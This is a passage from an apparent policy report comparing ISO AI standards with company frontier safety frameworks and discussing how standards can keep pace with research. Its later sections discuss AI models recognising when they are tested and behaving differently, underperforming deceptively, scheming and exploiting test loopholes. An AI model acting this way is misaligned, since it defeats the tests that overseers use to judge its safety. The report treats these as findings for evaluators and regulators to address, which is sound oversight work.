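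| Enquiry | National bodies vote and comment | Generative AI terms for the AI vocabulary |
| Approval | National bodies consider the final draft | Guidance on human oversight |
| Publication | ISO and IEC issue the text | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Review | The committee confirms, revises or withdraws it | Tests of classification software, under revision |

Each country has one vote, whatever the size of its delegation. In 2026 ISO's management board confirmed that this also holds when several committees share a project, according to the Japanese Standards Association's summary, *第96回TMB会合概要* (2026). Participating members must vote, and each country must submit a single position.

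A company has no vote, but it can place experts in several national committees and so influence several votes. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large technology companies do this. One contrasted well-paid experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) repeats the 80-hour figure as a general fact about Big Tech staff, although the figure seems to come from that one remark. These accounts are hard to test because there is little public data on who drafts what.

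ISO usually takes 18 to 36 months to develop a standard, but work can start well before that period and continue after it. SC 42 set up a group to study a management standard for AI in October 2019 and approved the project plan a year later. ISO published the result, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023, by which time ChatGPT had come out.

In October 2023 ISO registered a project to add generative AI to the committee's vocabulary standard. The amendment was still unpublished in June 2026, 32 months later. The delay is probably due more to procedure than to immature science. The draft, ISO (2025), defines an "AI model" as a "model used in an AI system", a definition that is very unlikely to have required new research.

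Including more people can also slow a project down. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said newcomers who could not regularly attend reopened questions the group had nearly settled. ISO has faster routes, including one that lets an outside organisation submit its own specification for approval. These routes involve less scrutiny, so a company or consortium can more easily get its preferred text adopted.

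After publication, ISO reviews a standard every five years. IEC's review periods range from 3 to 12 years.

### What a certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to direct its work on AI. The standard covers risk management and a policy for responsible use, according to *International Standards on AI*, an overview from OIML, the international body for legal metrology. Outside certifiers can check an organisation against these requirements, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the certifiers.

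ISO/IEC 23894 applies ISO 31000, ISO's general standard on risk management, to AI. Any organisation can adapt its guidance to its own circumstances (ISO, 2023), so it contains no requirements for a certifier to check. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) describes some of this guidance. Top management should keep final responsibility for risk, while a separate body oversees how it handles that risk. The organisation should decide how to define and measure the likelihood and consequences of an event, keep those measurements consistent, and treat several risks that occur together. It should also review public information about comparable systems.

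A company can meet all the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 and still release a dangerous model, because the standard doesn't set a limit for acceptable risk. Suppose two certified developers each test how often a new model helps with a cyberattack, compare the result with their own written limit and have a manager sign it off. The first company's limit is 1% and the second's is 30%. If the second company's model helps attackers 29% of the time, an auditor can truthfully report that the company followed its procedure.

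The certificate may also cover risks to the organisation rather than to other people, which is why the JRC objected to international AI standards. ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", whereas ISO 14971, a standard for medical devices, defines it in terms of harm.

A certificate still has some value because an auditor can find out whether anyone at a company is responsible for testing, and a company where nobody is responsible is unlikely to test well. A certificate for an organisation is also less likely to become outdated when a model is updated than a certificate for the model itself. Roberts and Ziosi name Anthropic as an early user of ISO/IEC 42001, but their interviewees said that few organisations have adopted international AI standards.

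SC 42 is also drafting ISO/IEC 42007, a framework for designing schemes that assess AI systems themselves. Comments on the draft closed on 3 November 2026. Such schemes would give buyers more of the information they want, though each would still need test methods and limits.

### What the companies write instead

Frontier safety frameworks are built around capability thresholds. A company decides in advance which abilities, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, would make a model too dangerous to develop or release without extra protection. It then tests its models for those abilities. The company promises to add safeguards if a model reaches a threshold, or to stop if the safeguards look insufficient.

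Anthropic introduced the first of these safety frameworks in 2023. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to write one, and 17 Chinese developers later made similar commitments. The EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 have since given these frameworks a legal role.

Companies can write and replace a framework much faster than SC 42 can write a standard. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind early that year, and by October all three companies had issued new versions. They had reason to update them. OpenAI, for example, wrote its first framework when GPT-4 was its newest model. About a year later it had much stronger models, and testers were examining them for "scheming" (covertly pursuing their own goals), which the framework did not cover.

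Companies can add a threshold within months, but they can remove one just as quickly. Even SB 53 lets developers revise the commitments in their frameworks. Comparisons of frameworks therefore go out of date quickly, and a commitment in a 2025 version may no longer apply.

### Five frameworks against the ISO standards

In October 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the comparison by Ziosi and colleagues. They compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards, mainly ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, but also ISO 14971 and a guide on writing safety into standards. They chose these five frameworks for being among the oldest and best established, without judging their quality.

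| Component | International standards | Company frameworks in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Management system | Top management is accountable, another body oversees it, and both have enough resources | Named officers or groups decide; most say little about resources |
| Risk criteria | Defined by likelihood and consequences | Capability thresholds, mostly in words and with little justification |
| Identifying risks | A broad search for sources, events and people affected | Mostly a fixed list of catastrophic risks |
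| Analysing risks | Several methods, leading to an estimate of likelihood and severity | Mostly tests of the model |
| Evaluating risks | Compare the risk with the criteria before and after safeguards, and record the result | Compare capabilities with thresholds, then decide on safeguards and release |
| Treating risks | Justify each measure, plan it and assess the remaining risk | Detailed lists of safeguards, with less on how to carry them out |

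The frameworks are ahead of the standards in several areas. Some companies have channels for reporting serious incidents, and some bring in outside testers, which the general risk standards rarely mention. Microsoft first looks for early signs of a dangerous ability and runs deeper tests only if it finds them. Google tests models with added tools because users will add them. The frameworks also list AI-specific safeguards that ISO/IEC 23894 mostly lacks, such as filtering misuse and releasing a model in stages.

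The ISO standards require organisations that follow them to explain why they chose their criteria, what they don't know and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. The companies' frameworks often leave out these explanations. Several cite red teaming as a way both to discover new risks and to test safeguards, without explaining how the two uses differ. A team that spends its time attacking known safeguards may discover few new risks.

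OpenAI's 2025 framework covered a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Meta's list was similar but did not require the risk to be measurable. Requiring measurability makes a framework easier to apply, but it excludes severe risks that nobody yet knows how to measure, which are the ones that make the evidence dilemma hardest.

Ziosi and colleagues compared published documents and acknowledge that companies may do more internally than they disclose. The lack of a stated justification for a threshold is therefore weak evidence that the company had none. But without one, a regulator or customer who reads the framework cannot judge whether the threshold is sensible.

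### One threshold worked through

A capability threshold is the level of capability at which a company's framework requires extra safeguards. For example, a framework might require them once a model raises a novice's chance of carrying out a biological attack by one percentage point. A risk criterion instead limits the likelihood of harm of a given severity. It might allow at most 0.001 additional biological attacks a year that kill 1,000 or more people, or one every 1,000 years.

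A simple estimate of the additional risk is

additional attacks per year = attempts per year × share that get past the safeguards × rise in the chance of success

All the figures in this table are invented:

| | Strong model, public, with safeguards | Strong model, staff only, no safeguards | Weaker model, public, no safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 20 | 0.02 | 20 |
| Share that get past the safeguards | 5% | 100% | 100% |
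| Rise in the chance of success | 2 points | 2 points | 0.2 points |
| Additional attacks per year | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |
| Reaches the capability threshold? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meets the risk criterion? | No | Yes | No |

The weaker model never reaches the threshold, so the framework does not require extra safeguards for it. Yet it adds twice as much risk as the strong public model and 100 times as much as the strong model that only staff can use. The threshold measures only the last of the three factors in the formula.

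The criterion also shows how good the safeguards must be. For the strong public model, they may let through at most

0.001 ÷ (20 × 0.02) = 0.25%

of attempts, or one in 400. By the method that gave 299 trials for a 1% failure rate, a tester would need 1,197 staged attempts without a success to show this with 95% confidence. The staged attempts would also have to resemble real ones.

The criterion is weak because nobody knows its inputs, so a company could pick ones that give the answer it wants. If there could be 2 to 200 attempts a year, and the model could raise the chance of success by 0.5 to 8 percentage points, the result for the strong public model ranges from 0.0005 to 0.8 attacks a year. The lower figure meets the criterion, but the upper one is 800 times the limit.

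Aviation can apply a criterion of this type. Failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely must occur less than once per billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. No manufacturer can test an aircraft for that long, so engineers calculate the rate from long records of how often parts fail. AI developers have no such records for attackers or safeguards.

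Capability thresholds are defensible for now, because a company can at least test for a capability. But any threshold depends on assumptions about how many people will try to misuse the model and how well the safeguards will stop them. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that companies link their thresholds to severity and likelihood and explain how they dealt with uncertainty. Even rough ranges would let outsiders see which assumption matters most. They would also help outsiders compare tiers within a framework, since it is unclear whether the same tier means the same level of risk for biological weapons as for automated AI research.

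### Attempts to join the two

The Frontier Model Forum is the natural place for companies to agree on common terms. It published an outline of what a safety framework contains in November 2024 and began a series of technical reports on frameworks in April 2025. Roberts and Ziosi observe that such documents often work like standards in practice. They come out faster than ISO standards, and the companies that build the models are more closely involved. But they also add to the overlapping guidance that several interviewees found overwhelming.

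Pistillo, of the AI testing group Apollo Research, proposes that companies replace their separate thresholds with a shared list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model must have before it can do something dangerous. For example, a model must be able to recognise a test before it can deliberately behave well only during tests. The Forum's members would agree on a first list, and a body such as ISO/IEC's SC 42 would then turn it into a standard that frameworks and laws could cite.

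Such a list would help with vague wording. OpenAI's first framework, for example, referred to "meaningfully improved" assistance with weapons, and careful readers could disagree about whether a model provides it. Smaller skills are easier to test, and testing them would give earlier warning. But the list would work only if its skills are necessary for the dangerous ability, and a model may reach that ability in a way the drafters did not foresee. The tests would still measure only capability, so they would not supply the likelihoods and severities that Ziosi and colleagues find missing.

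The comparison by Ziosi and colleagues is meant as groundwork for a future standard on frontier risk. It lists what the standard should contain for each of the six components, including clear triggers for outside testing and a decision on what happens if the evidence is insufficient. Its 23 authors include people from standards organisations, AI institutes and MLCommons, but nobody from the five companies.

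SC 42 had not taken up a standard of this kind by June 2026. None of the titles on its project list mentions frontier, general-purpose or agentic AI. The closest projects concern generative AI, red teaming and the data an incident report should contain. An agreed format for incident reports could be especially useful because it would let researchers combine reports from companies that now describe similar events differently.

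The most relevant project is ISO/IEC 42119-8, which Singapore proposed. ISO says it covers how to assess the quality of generative AI systems, including their safety, and how to interpret and document the results. Enterprise Singapore calls it the first international standard of its kind. ISO lists it as a technical specification, which is a type of document ISO uses when experts do not yet fully agree. It covers only systems that take text and return text, so it leaves out much of what makes an agent risky, such as its ability to run programs or spend money. If it takes ISO's usual 18 to 36 months from June 2026, it will appear between late 2027 and mid-2029.

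In July 2026 another standards body, ITU, set up a group to study how people and AI agents can identify one another and how agents can stay accountable, according to CADE's *ITU launches focus group on trust and identity for autonomous AI agents* (2026). Identity is a sensible subject for a standard because agents from different companies will have to recognise each other, but an identity standard doesn't help anyone decide whether a given agent is safe.

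### Should industry write the standards?

The best argument for letting AI companies write the standards is that they have the evidence. They run the most tests, see how people use and attack their models, and know which safeguards failed. A committee without this information may require a safeguard that doesn't work. The comparison supports this argument, since many of the AI-specific measures missing from ISO's standards come from the companies' frameworks.

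Industry can also point to the internet, where ISO's standards had little success and people adopted those of a newer, more flexible body, the Internet Engineering Task Force. Roberts and Ziosi explain why this precedent does not carry over well to safety standards. A computer that doesn't follow the internet's shared rules can't connect, so companies have their own reasons to write good rules and follow them. But a safety standard mostly protects other people while the developer bears the expense and delay, so companies have an incentive to weaken it.

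OpenAI's 2025 framework considers marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond a chosen baseline. If the baseline includes competitors' models, one careless release lowers the marginal risk of every similar model that follows, and each company can then justify its own release without lying about the evidence. Marginal risk is a reasonable way to judge a single decision, but a standard based on it could let the total risk rise without any company breaking the rules. Someone other than the companies should therefore choose the baseline.

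Companies also rarely disclose the threat models their frameworks refer to, which describe how an attacker might use an AI model to cause harm. A committee would therefore have to accept a threshold without seeing the reasoning behind it.

Keeping companies out would not solve this problem, and SC 42 already has some of the disadvantages of doing so. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described some established technology companies as very influential in SC 42, while OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent. The committee therefore gets a good deal of industry influence without much of the evidence from the most advanced models. The newer companies have little reason to learn its procedures, because their products work without its standards.

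It would be better if companies drafted test methods and lists of safeguards, while people who do not profit from a release set the tolerable level of risk. The Frontier Model Forum could, in principle, submit such a draft through ISO's faster route for outside specifications. The main danger would be that national standards bodies approve it without seeing the data behind it. ISO could reduce that danger by requiring the Forum to submit its members' test results, including failures, with the draft, and by letting independent reviewers see confidential material.

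## What the cases share, where they differ, and how standards can be kept current

Company frameworks, ISO standards and government guidance all rely on tests of AI models. These tests are useful only if models behave in them roughly as they do in real use. Since 2024, researchers have found that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so it is less safe to assume that they do. Several documents described in earlier sections address this finding, so it shows how quickly a scientific result can reach standards and policy.

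### How well models recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) traces research on whether AI models can tell they are being tested back to an anecdote from 2024. During a retrieval task, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus remarked that somebody might have inserted some of the material as a joke or to see whether it was paying attention. Laine and colleagues published a benchmark that year that included the question, but only with short excerpts of text. The first systematic measurement, and so the first solid evidence, came in 2025, when Needham and colleagues used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources.

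EvalDetectBench, by the research group LASR Labs and the UK's AI Security Institute, updates that measurement. The researchers showed each model transcripts of an AI at work and asked it up to five closed questions about whether each transcript came from a test. A transcript's score is the share of answers that pointed to a test. They used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. For each model, they calculated how often a randomly chosen test transcript scored higher than a randomly chosen one from real use, counting ties as half. Guessing would give a result of 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. Results for twelve models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

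Other researchers examined the models' internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use this activity to separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that the signal distinguishing the two is stronger in larger models.

Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, which does not show that they think about it unprompted or act on it. They cite experiments in which strengthening or removing the internal signal of being tested changed some models' safety-related behaviour. A model may behave better because it is being tested, or worse because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences. Reading the model's written reasoning catches only some cases, since models that do not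 reason in writing mention tests less than 1% of the time.

A rough calculation shows what this does to a test result. Suppose a model recognises a share r of test tasks, always behaves well when it does, and never mistakes real use for a test. Then

failure rate in the test = failure rate in use × (1 − r)

With r at 80%, a model that fails in 5% of real tasks fails in only 1% of test tasks. A run of 299 clean trials, which would normally support a limit of 1%, then supports only a limit of 5%. Nobody can make this correction yet, because EvalDetectBench scores do not convert into r, and r also depends on how often the model acts on what it recognises.

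### What the documents do with the finding

The EU code of practice came first and went furthest. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers. The glossary's example of deception is a model that detects a test and underperforms. The chapter also lists a model's "ability to know if it is being evaluated" among the possible sources of systemic risk that companies draw on when identifying risks. The deception clause suggests techniques such as fine-tuning and prompt engineering but sets no tolerable level of test recognition. An official checking compliance could still ask a company how well its model recognises the tests it passed, and what the company did about it.

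The code dates from July 2025, the same year as the first systematic measurement, and both scientific assessments came later. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues listed test recognition among the key developments of the year and warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. They added that research on what causes the ability and whether it can be prevented is at an early stage. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) followed in July. The panel notes that a person could also instruct a model to do worse in a test. It describes inspecting a model's internal activity and tracking its behaviour after release as partial answers. Outside evaluators can inspect a closed model's internal activity only if the developer gives them deeper access.

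So the requirement came before the two syntheses that might have justified it. A synthesis would have added little for the code's drafters, because they were specialists who could follow the research directly and AI companies were already reporting the behaviour in their own publications. Syntheses are more useful to a national delegation or a ministry without such specialists.

NIST has been more cautious. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) mentions the finding in one sentence, as a reason to keep measuring systems after release, and sets no requirement. The report draws on 87 papers and on workshops held in April and May 2025, and was published in March 2026. NIST has also published suggestions on a related problem, models that exploit loopholes in a test to score higher than their ability warrants.

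The government institutes come closest to practical instructions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) treats cues that reveal a test as a threat to external validity. It says evaluators "should" report any awareness of being tested that a model expresses and discuss how it may affect the result. They should not take silence as proof that the model noticed nothing. These are recommendations, and the document does not cover tests of how a model tends to behave, where recognizing the test can distort results the most.

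ISO does not appear to have published a requirement on the subject, though SC 42's projects on red teaming and on testing generative AI would be natural places for one. The EU code is therefore the only one of these texts with a requirement, and it applies only to companies that signed the code.

### The nine cases side by side

| Case | Source of evidence | Translator | Time taken | Legal force | Revision rule |
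|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation dose limits | Long-term studies of exposed people, reviewed by UNSCEAR | ICRP, then the IAEA and governments | 6 years from ICRP's 1990 advice to the IAEA standard, nearly 10 to the EU's national deadline | Binding in national law | The IAEA must consider ICRP's advice; no fixed date |
| International AI Safety Report | Published research, some of it by AI companies | None assigned | 13 months between editions | None | Roughly yearly by custom, with updates between editions |
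| UN scientific panel | Published research | None assigned | About 3 months | None | One report a year, under a UN resolution |
| EU code of practice | Research, company practice and consultations | 13 independent experts | 9 months | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | AI Office may encourage updates; no fixed date |
| European harmonised standards | Accepted practice and experts' experience | CEN and CENELEC's committee, with advice from the JRC | 41 months from request to first citation | Voluntary, with presumption of conformity | Commission may withdraw a citation after an objection |
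| US guidance and White House accord | Workshop, incidents and older cybersecurity guidance | Three agencies; six companies | 5 months for the agencies' practices; 8 weeks planned for the companies' standards | Voluntary | No fixed date |
| California's SB 53 | Expert report | Governor's working group, then the legislature | 12 months from veto to law | Binding | Yearly recommendations, which the legislature may ignore |
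| Government AI institutes | Their own joint tests | The institutes | 20 months from launch to first guidance | None | No fixed date |
| ISO standards and company frameworks | Experts' experience; companies' own tests | SC 42; the companies | 18 to 36 months; a few months | Mostly voluntary, but California can enforce a company's framework | Five years at ISO; yearly under the EU code |

The times have different starting and end points, so small differences between the rows mean nothing. The large ones are still informative.

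None of the AI cases has a body that must respond when an assessment changes, whereas the IAEA must respond when ICRP changes its advice.

### What explains the delays

The fast pace of AI, which is usually blamed for slow rules, does not explain the differences in the table well. Everyone who wrote AI rules in 2025 and 2026 faced the same technology, yet three American agencies finished their incident practices in five months, while CEN and CENELEC needed 41 months for one standard on management systems. Rules can also be slow when the hazard does not change. Radiation does the same damage every year, yet European countries had until 2000 to adopt a limit that ICRP recommended in 1990, and the United States never adopted it. The pace of AI does, however, make a delay more harmful.

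Weak measurement explains more, but mainly what the rules contain. Nobody has a good test for accuracy or robustness, and Europe has no general draft standard on either. But drafters can write a duty before the measurement exists, as the clause on deceptive models shows. Whoever checks compliance then has to deal with the difficulty. Weak measurement explains less about delays, because some of the slowest documents needed hardly any measurement. The European standard on logging is late, and SC 42 has spent years on definitions for generative AI.

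Disagreement over acceptable risk clearly stopped the American dose limit from changing. The commissioners had the same survivor data as everyone else but judged the costs and benefits differently. In the AI cases, disagreement mostly led drafters to leave the decision to companies. The EU code, SB 53, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 all let companies choose their own tolerable level of risk. Some of the speed in the table comes from drafters not having to make this decision, which was the hardest one.

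The number of parties who must agree fits how long each case took better than any of these explanations. Six companies plan to finish in eight weeks, three agencies took five months, and thirteen experts took nine months, while committees of national delegations take years. The UN panel is an exception. Its 40 members produced a report in three months, but they had to agree only broadly and the report is not binding. Nine cases are too few to show that the number of parties determines the time needed. Large committees may also be slow because governments give them the texts with the greatest legal consequences.

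### Credible, relevant and legitimate

Using small groups may produce rules faster, but research on science advice suggests that it would also have drawbacks. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003) argued that scientific information tends to influence action when its audience finds it credible (the evidence is sound), salient (it is relevant to the decision at hand) and legitimate (the process was fair to people with different interests and values). Efforts to improve one of these qualities can damage another.

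The White House standards are likely to be highly relevant, since six companies are writing them for their own controls. Outsiders have little reason to find them legitimate or credible, because they don't know who is drafting them or on what evidence. JTC 21 has a stronger claim to legitimacy because its process includes national votes and a public enquiry. These steps make it slower, and critics still object that most of its experts come from companies and consultancies.

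The International AI Safety Report has a different weakness. Most specialists find its evidence credible, but it does little to help a committee choose between two test methods. The report would be more relevant if standards committees gave its writers a list of questions. But this would also bring the writers closer to making recommendations, which the chair of both assessments has good reason to avoid.

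Test recognition met little resistance on any of these counts. Independent groups found it, developers reported it, and accepting it does not commit anyone to a level of risk. Proposals for numerical thresholds have none of these advantages, so they will probably become rules much more slowly.

### Fixed duties and replaceable tests

Drafters can put requirements that should last in a standard's main text and material that will become outdated in an annex. The main text could require every developer to measure how well its model recognises when it is being tested, and to publish the figure beside the test score. The annex would hold the questions, transcripts and software.

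The short history of this measurement shows why the division matters. In 2025 Needham and colleagues chose five questions that worked well with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and asked every model those questions. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions can understate another model's ability by up to 0.08 on the scale from 0.5 to 1. They also found that the choice of real transcripts biases the result. Models of every family tended to judge that transcripts written by Claude came from real use. Which AI wrote a transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in the scores and could change which model ranked highest.

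If SC 42 had started a standard in mid-2025 and put the five questions in its requirements, the method would have been out of date by September 2026, before ISO's usual minimum of 18 months had passed. If the questions had been in a separate annex, the main duty could have stayed the same and only the annex would have needed replacing. EvalDetectBench already works similarly, since its users can swap the transcripts and add tests.

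An annex saves no time if a committee has to vote on it like the rest of the text. ISO avoids this problem for country codes by letting a maintenance agency add countries to the list without reopening the standard. Unlike a new country code, though, a new set of tests can make a product unlawful. If the limit is a 5% failure rate, a model that fails 2% of the old tasks and 6% of the new ones would go from passing to failing without having changed. Whoever maintains the annex would then be deciding how much risk to tolerate.

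Whoever maintains the test could run the old and new task sets on the same models for a few months and publish the results. If the new tasks only replace leaked ones and the scores barely change, the update can go through without a vote. If many models would change from pass to fail, a regulator who answers to the public should decide whether to adjust the limit.

### Review dates, expiry dates and provisional texts

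How often should somebody review the tests? One approach is to decide how much more capable models may become in the meantime. If capability doubles every d months and drafters will accept growth by a factor of k, the longest sensible interval is

d × log₂(k)

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. The UN panel's estimate is every four to seven months. If drafters accept fourfold growth between reviews, they should review the tests every 8 to 14 months. ISO's five-year review is far too slow for such tests, although it may suit a standard on management responsibilities.

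A review date forces someone to look at the evidence but not to act on it. The NRC spent 14 years considering a revision of its radiation rules and then dropped it. An expiry date puts more pressure on decision-makers, but it also favours anyone who prefers no rule, since they only have to block the renewal.

A safer option would be to let the presumption of conformity lapse, for example after two years, unless the European Commission renewed it. If it lapsed, companies would still have to obey the AI Act but would lose the easiest way to prove that they do. Companies that value certainty would therefore have a reason to help finish the next edition of the standard. The Commission would have to review standards on time, though, or careful companies would lose the benefit through no fault of their own.

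Standards bodies can also publish a text as provisional. ISO can issue a publicly available specification, which it must convert or withdraw after at most six years. NIST circulates drafts for comment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened a draft to comment for 60 days from 30 January 2026 and called the practices in it preliminary. Drafters can then receive comments such as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which offered findings on the reliability of AI agents, before they finalize the text.

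Readers sometimes treat a provisional text as final. By July the network of government institutes had built its own guidance on the NIST draft. This spread useful advice quickly, but if NIST later corrects a practice, the network has to correct its guidance too. Anyone who reuses a draft should therefore record which version they used and who will check for changes.

Insurers might keep standards current for commercial reasons. Trout and colleagues want insurers to recognise private standards for AI agents that an organisation maintains and updates, much as insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with electrical hazards. Unlike a standards committee, an insurer loses money when a dangerous system passes an outdated standard. But this incentive is weaker when insurers exclude a risk instead of managing it, as some have begun to do. The proposal would have insurers use test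 scores to set prices, so a model that behaves better when it detects a test could be insured too cheaply. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so the proposal also serves a commercial interest.

### Living guidelines in medicine

Doctors have a milder form of the same problem. *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?* (Shojania et al., 2007) followed 100 medical reviews and found that half needed an update within 5.5 years. For 7% of the reviews, important new evidence already existed on the day of publication.

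One way to keep guidance current is a living guideline. A standing team continually searches for new studies and reconsiders an individual recommendation when the evidence on it changes, while the rest of the guideline stays in force. The World Health Organization (WHO) did this for COVID-19 drugs. British researchers announced in June 2020 that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths, and WHO issued a recommendation on steroids 11 weeks later. In October a large trial found little or no benefit from the antiviral remdesivir, and WHO advised against it within about five weeks.

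Working at this speed requires permanent staff. Michelson and Reuter (2019) estimated that one conventional systematic review costs about $141,000. A living guideline needs people with the same skills for as long as it stays open, and they have to keep searching even in months when nothing changes. The expense is justified only where decisions are important, the evidence is uncertain and new studies are likely to change the advice. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities meet all three conditions, but standards bodies should not try to make everything living, because some standards, such as one on who signs a risk report, do not.

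Evidence about AI also accumulates differently from evidence about drugs. Doctors learn more about the same drug from each new trial of dexamethasone, and reviewers can pool the results. A new AI test usually concerns a new model, and pooling its results with those of older models could hide important changes between them. Findings about test methods stay useful for longer. For example, the discovery that transcripts written by different models bias a measurement will help testers for years, whichever models they test. A living standard for AI should therefore focus on how to test models and leave results for particular models to a database.

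By September 2022, WHO had more data and changed its advice on remdesivir again, conditionally recommending the drug for patients with severe COVID-19. Doctors can cope with such reversals because a guideline allows for judgement and the next patient can get different treatment. Switching is harder for a company that has built a testing programme around a requirement.

### Certainty, and laws that cite a dated edition

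Companies can fairly complain about rules that keep changing, because they need time to build tests, train staff and sign contracts with auditors. Frequent changes also favour the largest developers, which can afford a team to follow them. And if a requirement may disappear next year, it makes sense for companies to delay complying with it.

A regulator can prevent much of this uncertainty by announcing changes on fixed dates, giving several months' notice, and stating that models which passed the old tests stay lawful unless new evidence shows a serious danger. Companies would then know when the tests may change and what happens to products already on sale. They still would not know what future tests will contain, but some tests have to stay secret anyway.

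The law can keep an old edition of a standard in use even when the standards body updates it quickly. When an American federal agency incorporates a standard by reference, it adopts one edition, and later editions do not apply until the agency amends its rule. In Europe, the presumption of conformity also applies to the edition cited in the Official Journal. Even if a committee corrected a flawed test in a month, companies would still have a legal reason to use the old one.

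If a law cited "the latest edition" of a standard, the lag would disappear, but a private committee could then change the law without a vote or a public decision. This is a serious objection when companies supply much of the committee's staff. Lawmakers could instead cite a dated edition and give the regulator a deadline, say 90 days, to adopt each new one or publish reasons for refusing. The regulator would still decide which edition applies, but it could no longer keep an obsolete one in force by doing nothing. The deadline is realistic, since the European Commission took about three months to cite its first AI standard.

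### Faster updates and unreliable results

A standard that follows new research quickly will also pick up more mistakes. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, argue that AI research is growing faster than its weak checks can handle. Yearly publications in information and computer science rose 72% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 26% in biomedical and clinical research.

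Here, a result is reproducible if an independent team reaches the same finding with its own materials and a different method or dataset. In other sciences, results often fail this test, and often fail even a close repetition of the original study. Researchers planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent cancer papers, managed 50, and found effects that were on average 85% smaller than the original ones. In psychology, 36 of 100 repeated studies gave a significant result in the original direction. In economics, a well-known 2010 paper on public debt and growth was found to contain calculation errors after governments had already used it to support spending cuts.

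Nobody has a comparable figure for AI. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams count how many NeurIPS papers mention GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The number has increased, but it is weak evidence of reliability, because a paper can link to code that doesn't run, or that runs but repeats a mistake. Failure rates from cancer biology can't be applied to AI either. Rerunning a computer test is much cheaper than rerunning a laboratory experiment, but once a company withdraws a model, nobody can repeat the original test.

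The authors want researchers to register their plans in advance, use larger samples and publish negative results. Publishing negative results may be the most valuable of the three for safety standards. If four of five teams find that a safeguard fails, but only the fifth team publishes, a committee could make a useless measure compulsory.

A committee can safely rely on the finding that models can recognize when they are being tested, because different groups have reached it by questioning models, reading their written reasoning and examining their internal activity. The ranking of particular models on this ability is much less secure because it can change with the choice of transcripts, so committees should not write it into a rule.

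Waiting for a second team to reproduce a result takes months, so the amount of checking behind a requirement should depend on what the requirement does. One careful study is enough to justify a duty to report something, since a mistake would lead to some unnecessary paperwork. A pass mark that can keep a product off the market should wait until an independent team has reproduced the result.

### What citation counts can show

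In *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined 17.5 million policy documents in Overton, a searchable index. Only 7.7% contained a reference to scholarly work that Overton could detect. Those documents averaged about 18 such references each, and one had 14,633.

Officials may have used research in some of the other 92.3% too, because they can use it without citing it and Overton can miss a reference. Overton finds scholarly works through Crossref, a registry of publications. The preprint server that most AI researchers use registers its papers elsewhere, so Overton may undercount AI research in particular. In American consultations on AI, about two-fifths of the research articles that commenters cited were preprints. Murat and colleagues also found that detected references vary widely by country, language, type of source and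 year, so a low figure for a country may reflect how Overton covers it.

Citation counts are most useful for comparing similar documents, such as one agency's consultation papers over several years. They can show which fields and institutions the agency's officials read, but not whether a study changed a decision.

Counting citations would give the wrong answer about how much research on test recognition has influenced standards and policy. The count would include NIST's sentence on the subject, which has a citation but is not binding, and miss the EU code's clause on deceptive models, which binds every signatory but cites no study.

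Drafting records are better evidence. Standards bodies could make them routine by publishing each clause with a list of the studies it rests on and the results that would make the committee reopen it. Researchers could then trace a study's influence directly, and the committee would know which clauses to revise when a study turned out to be wrong.
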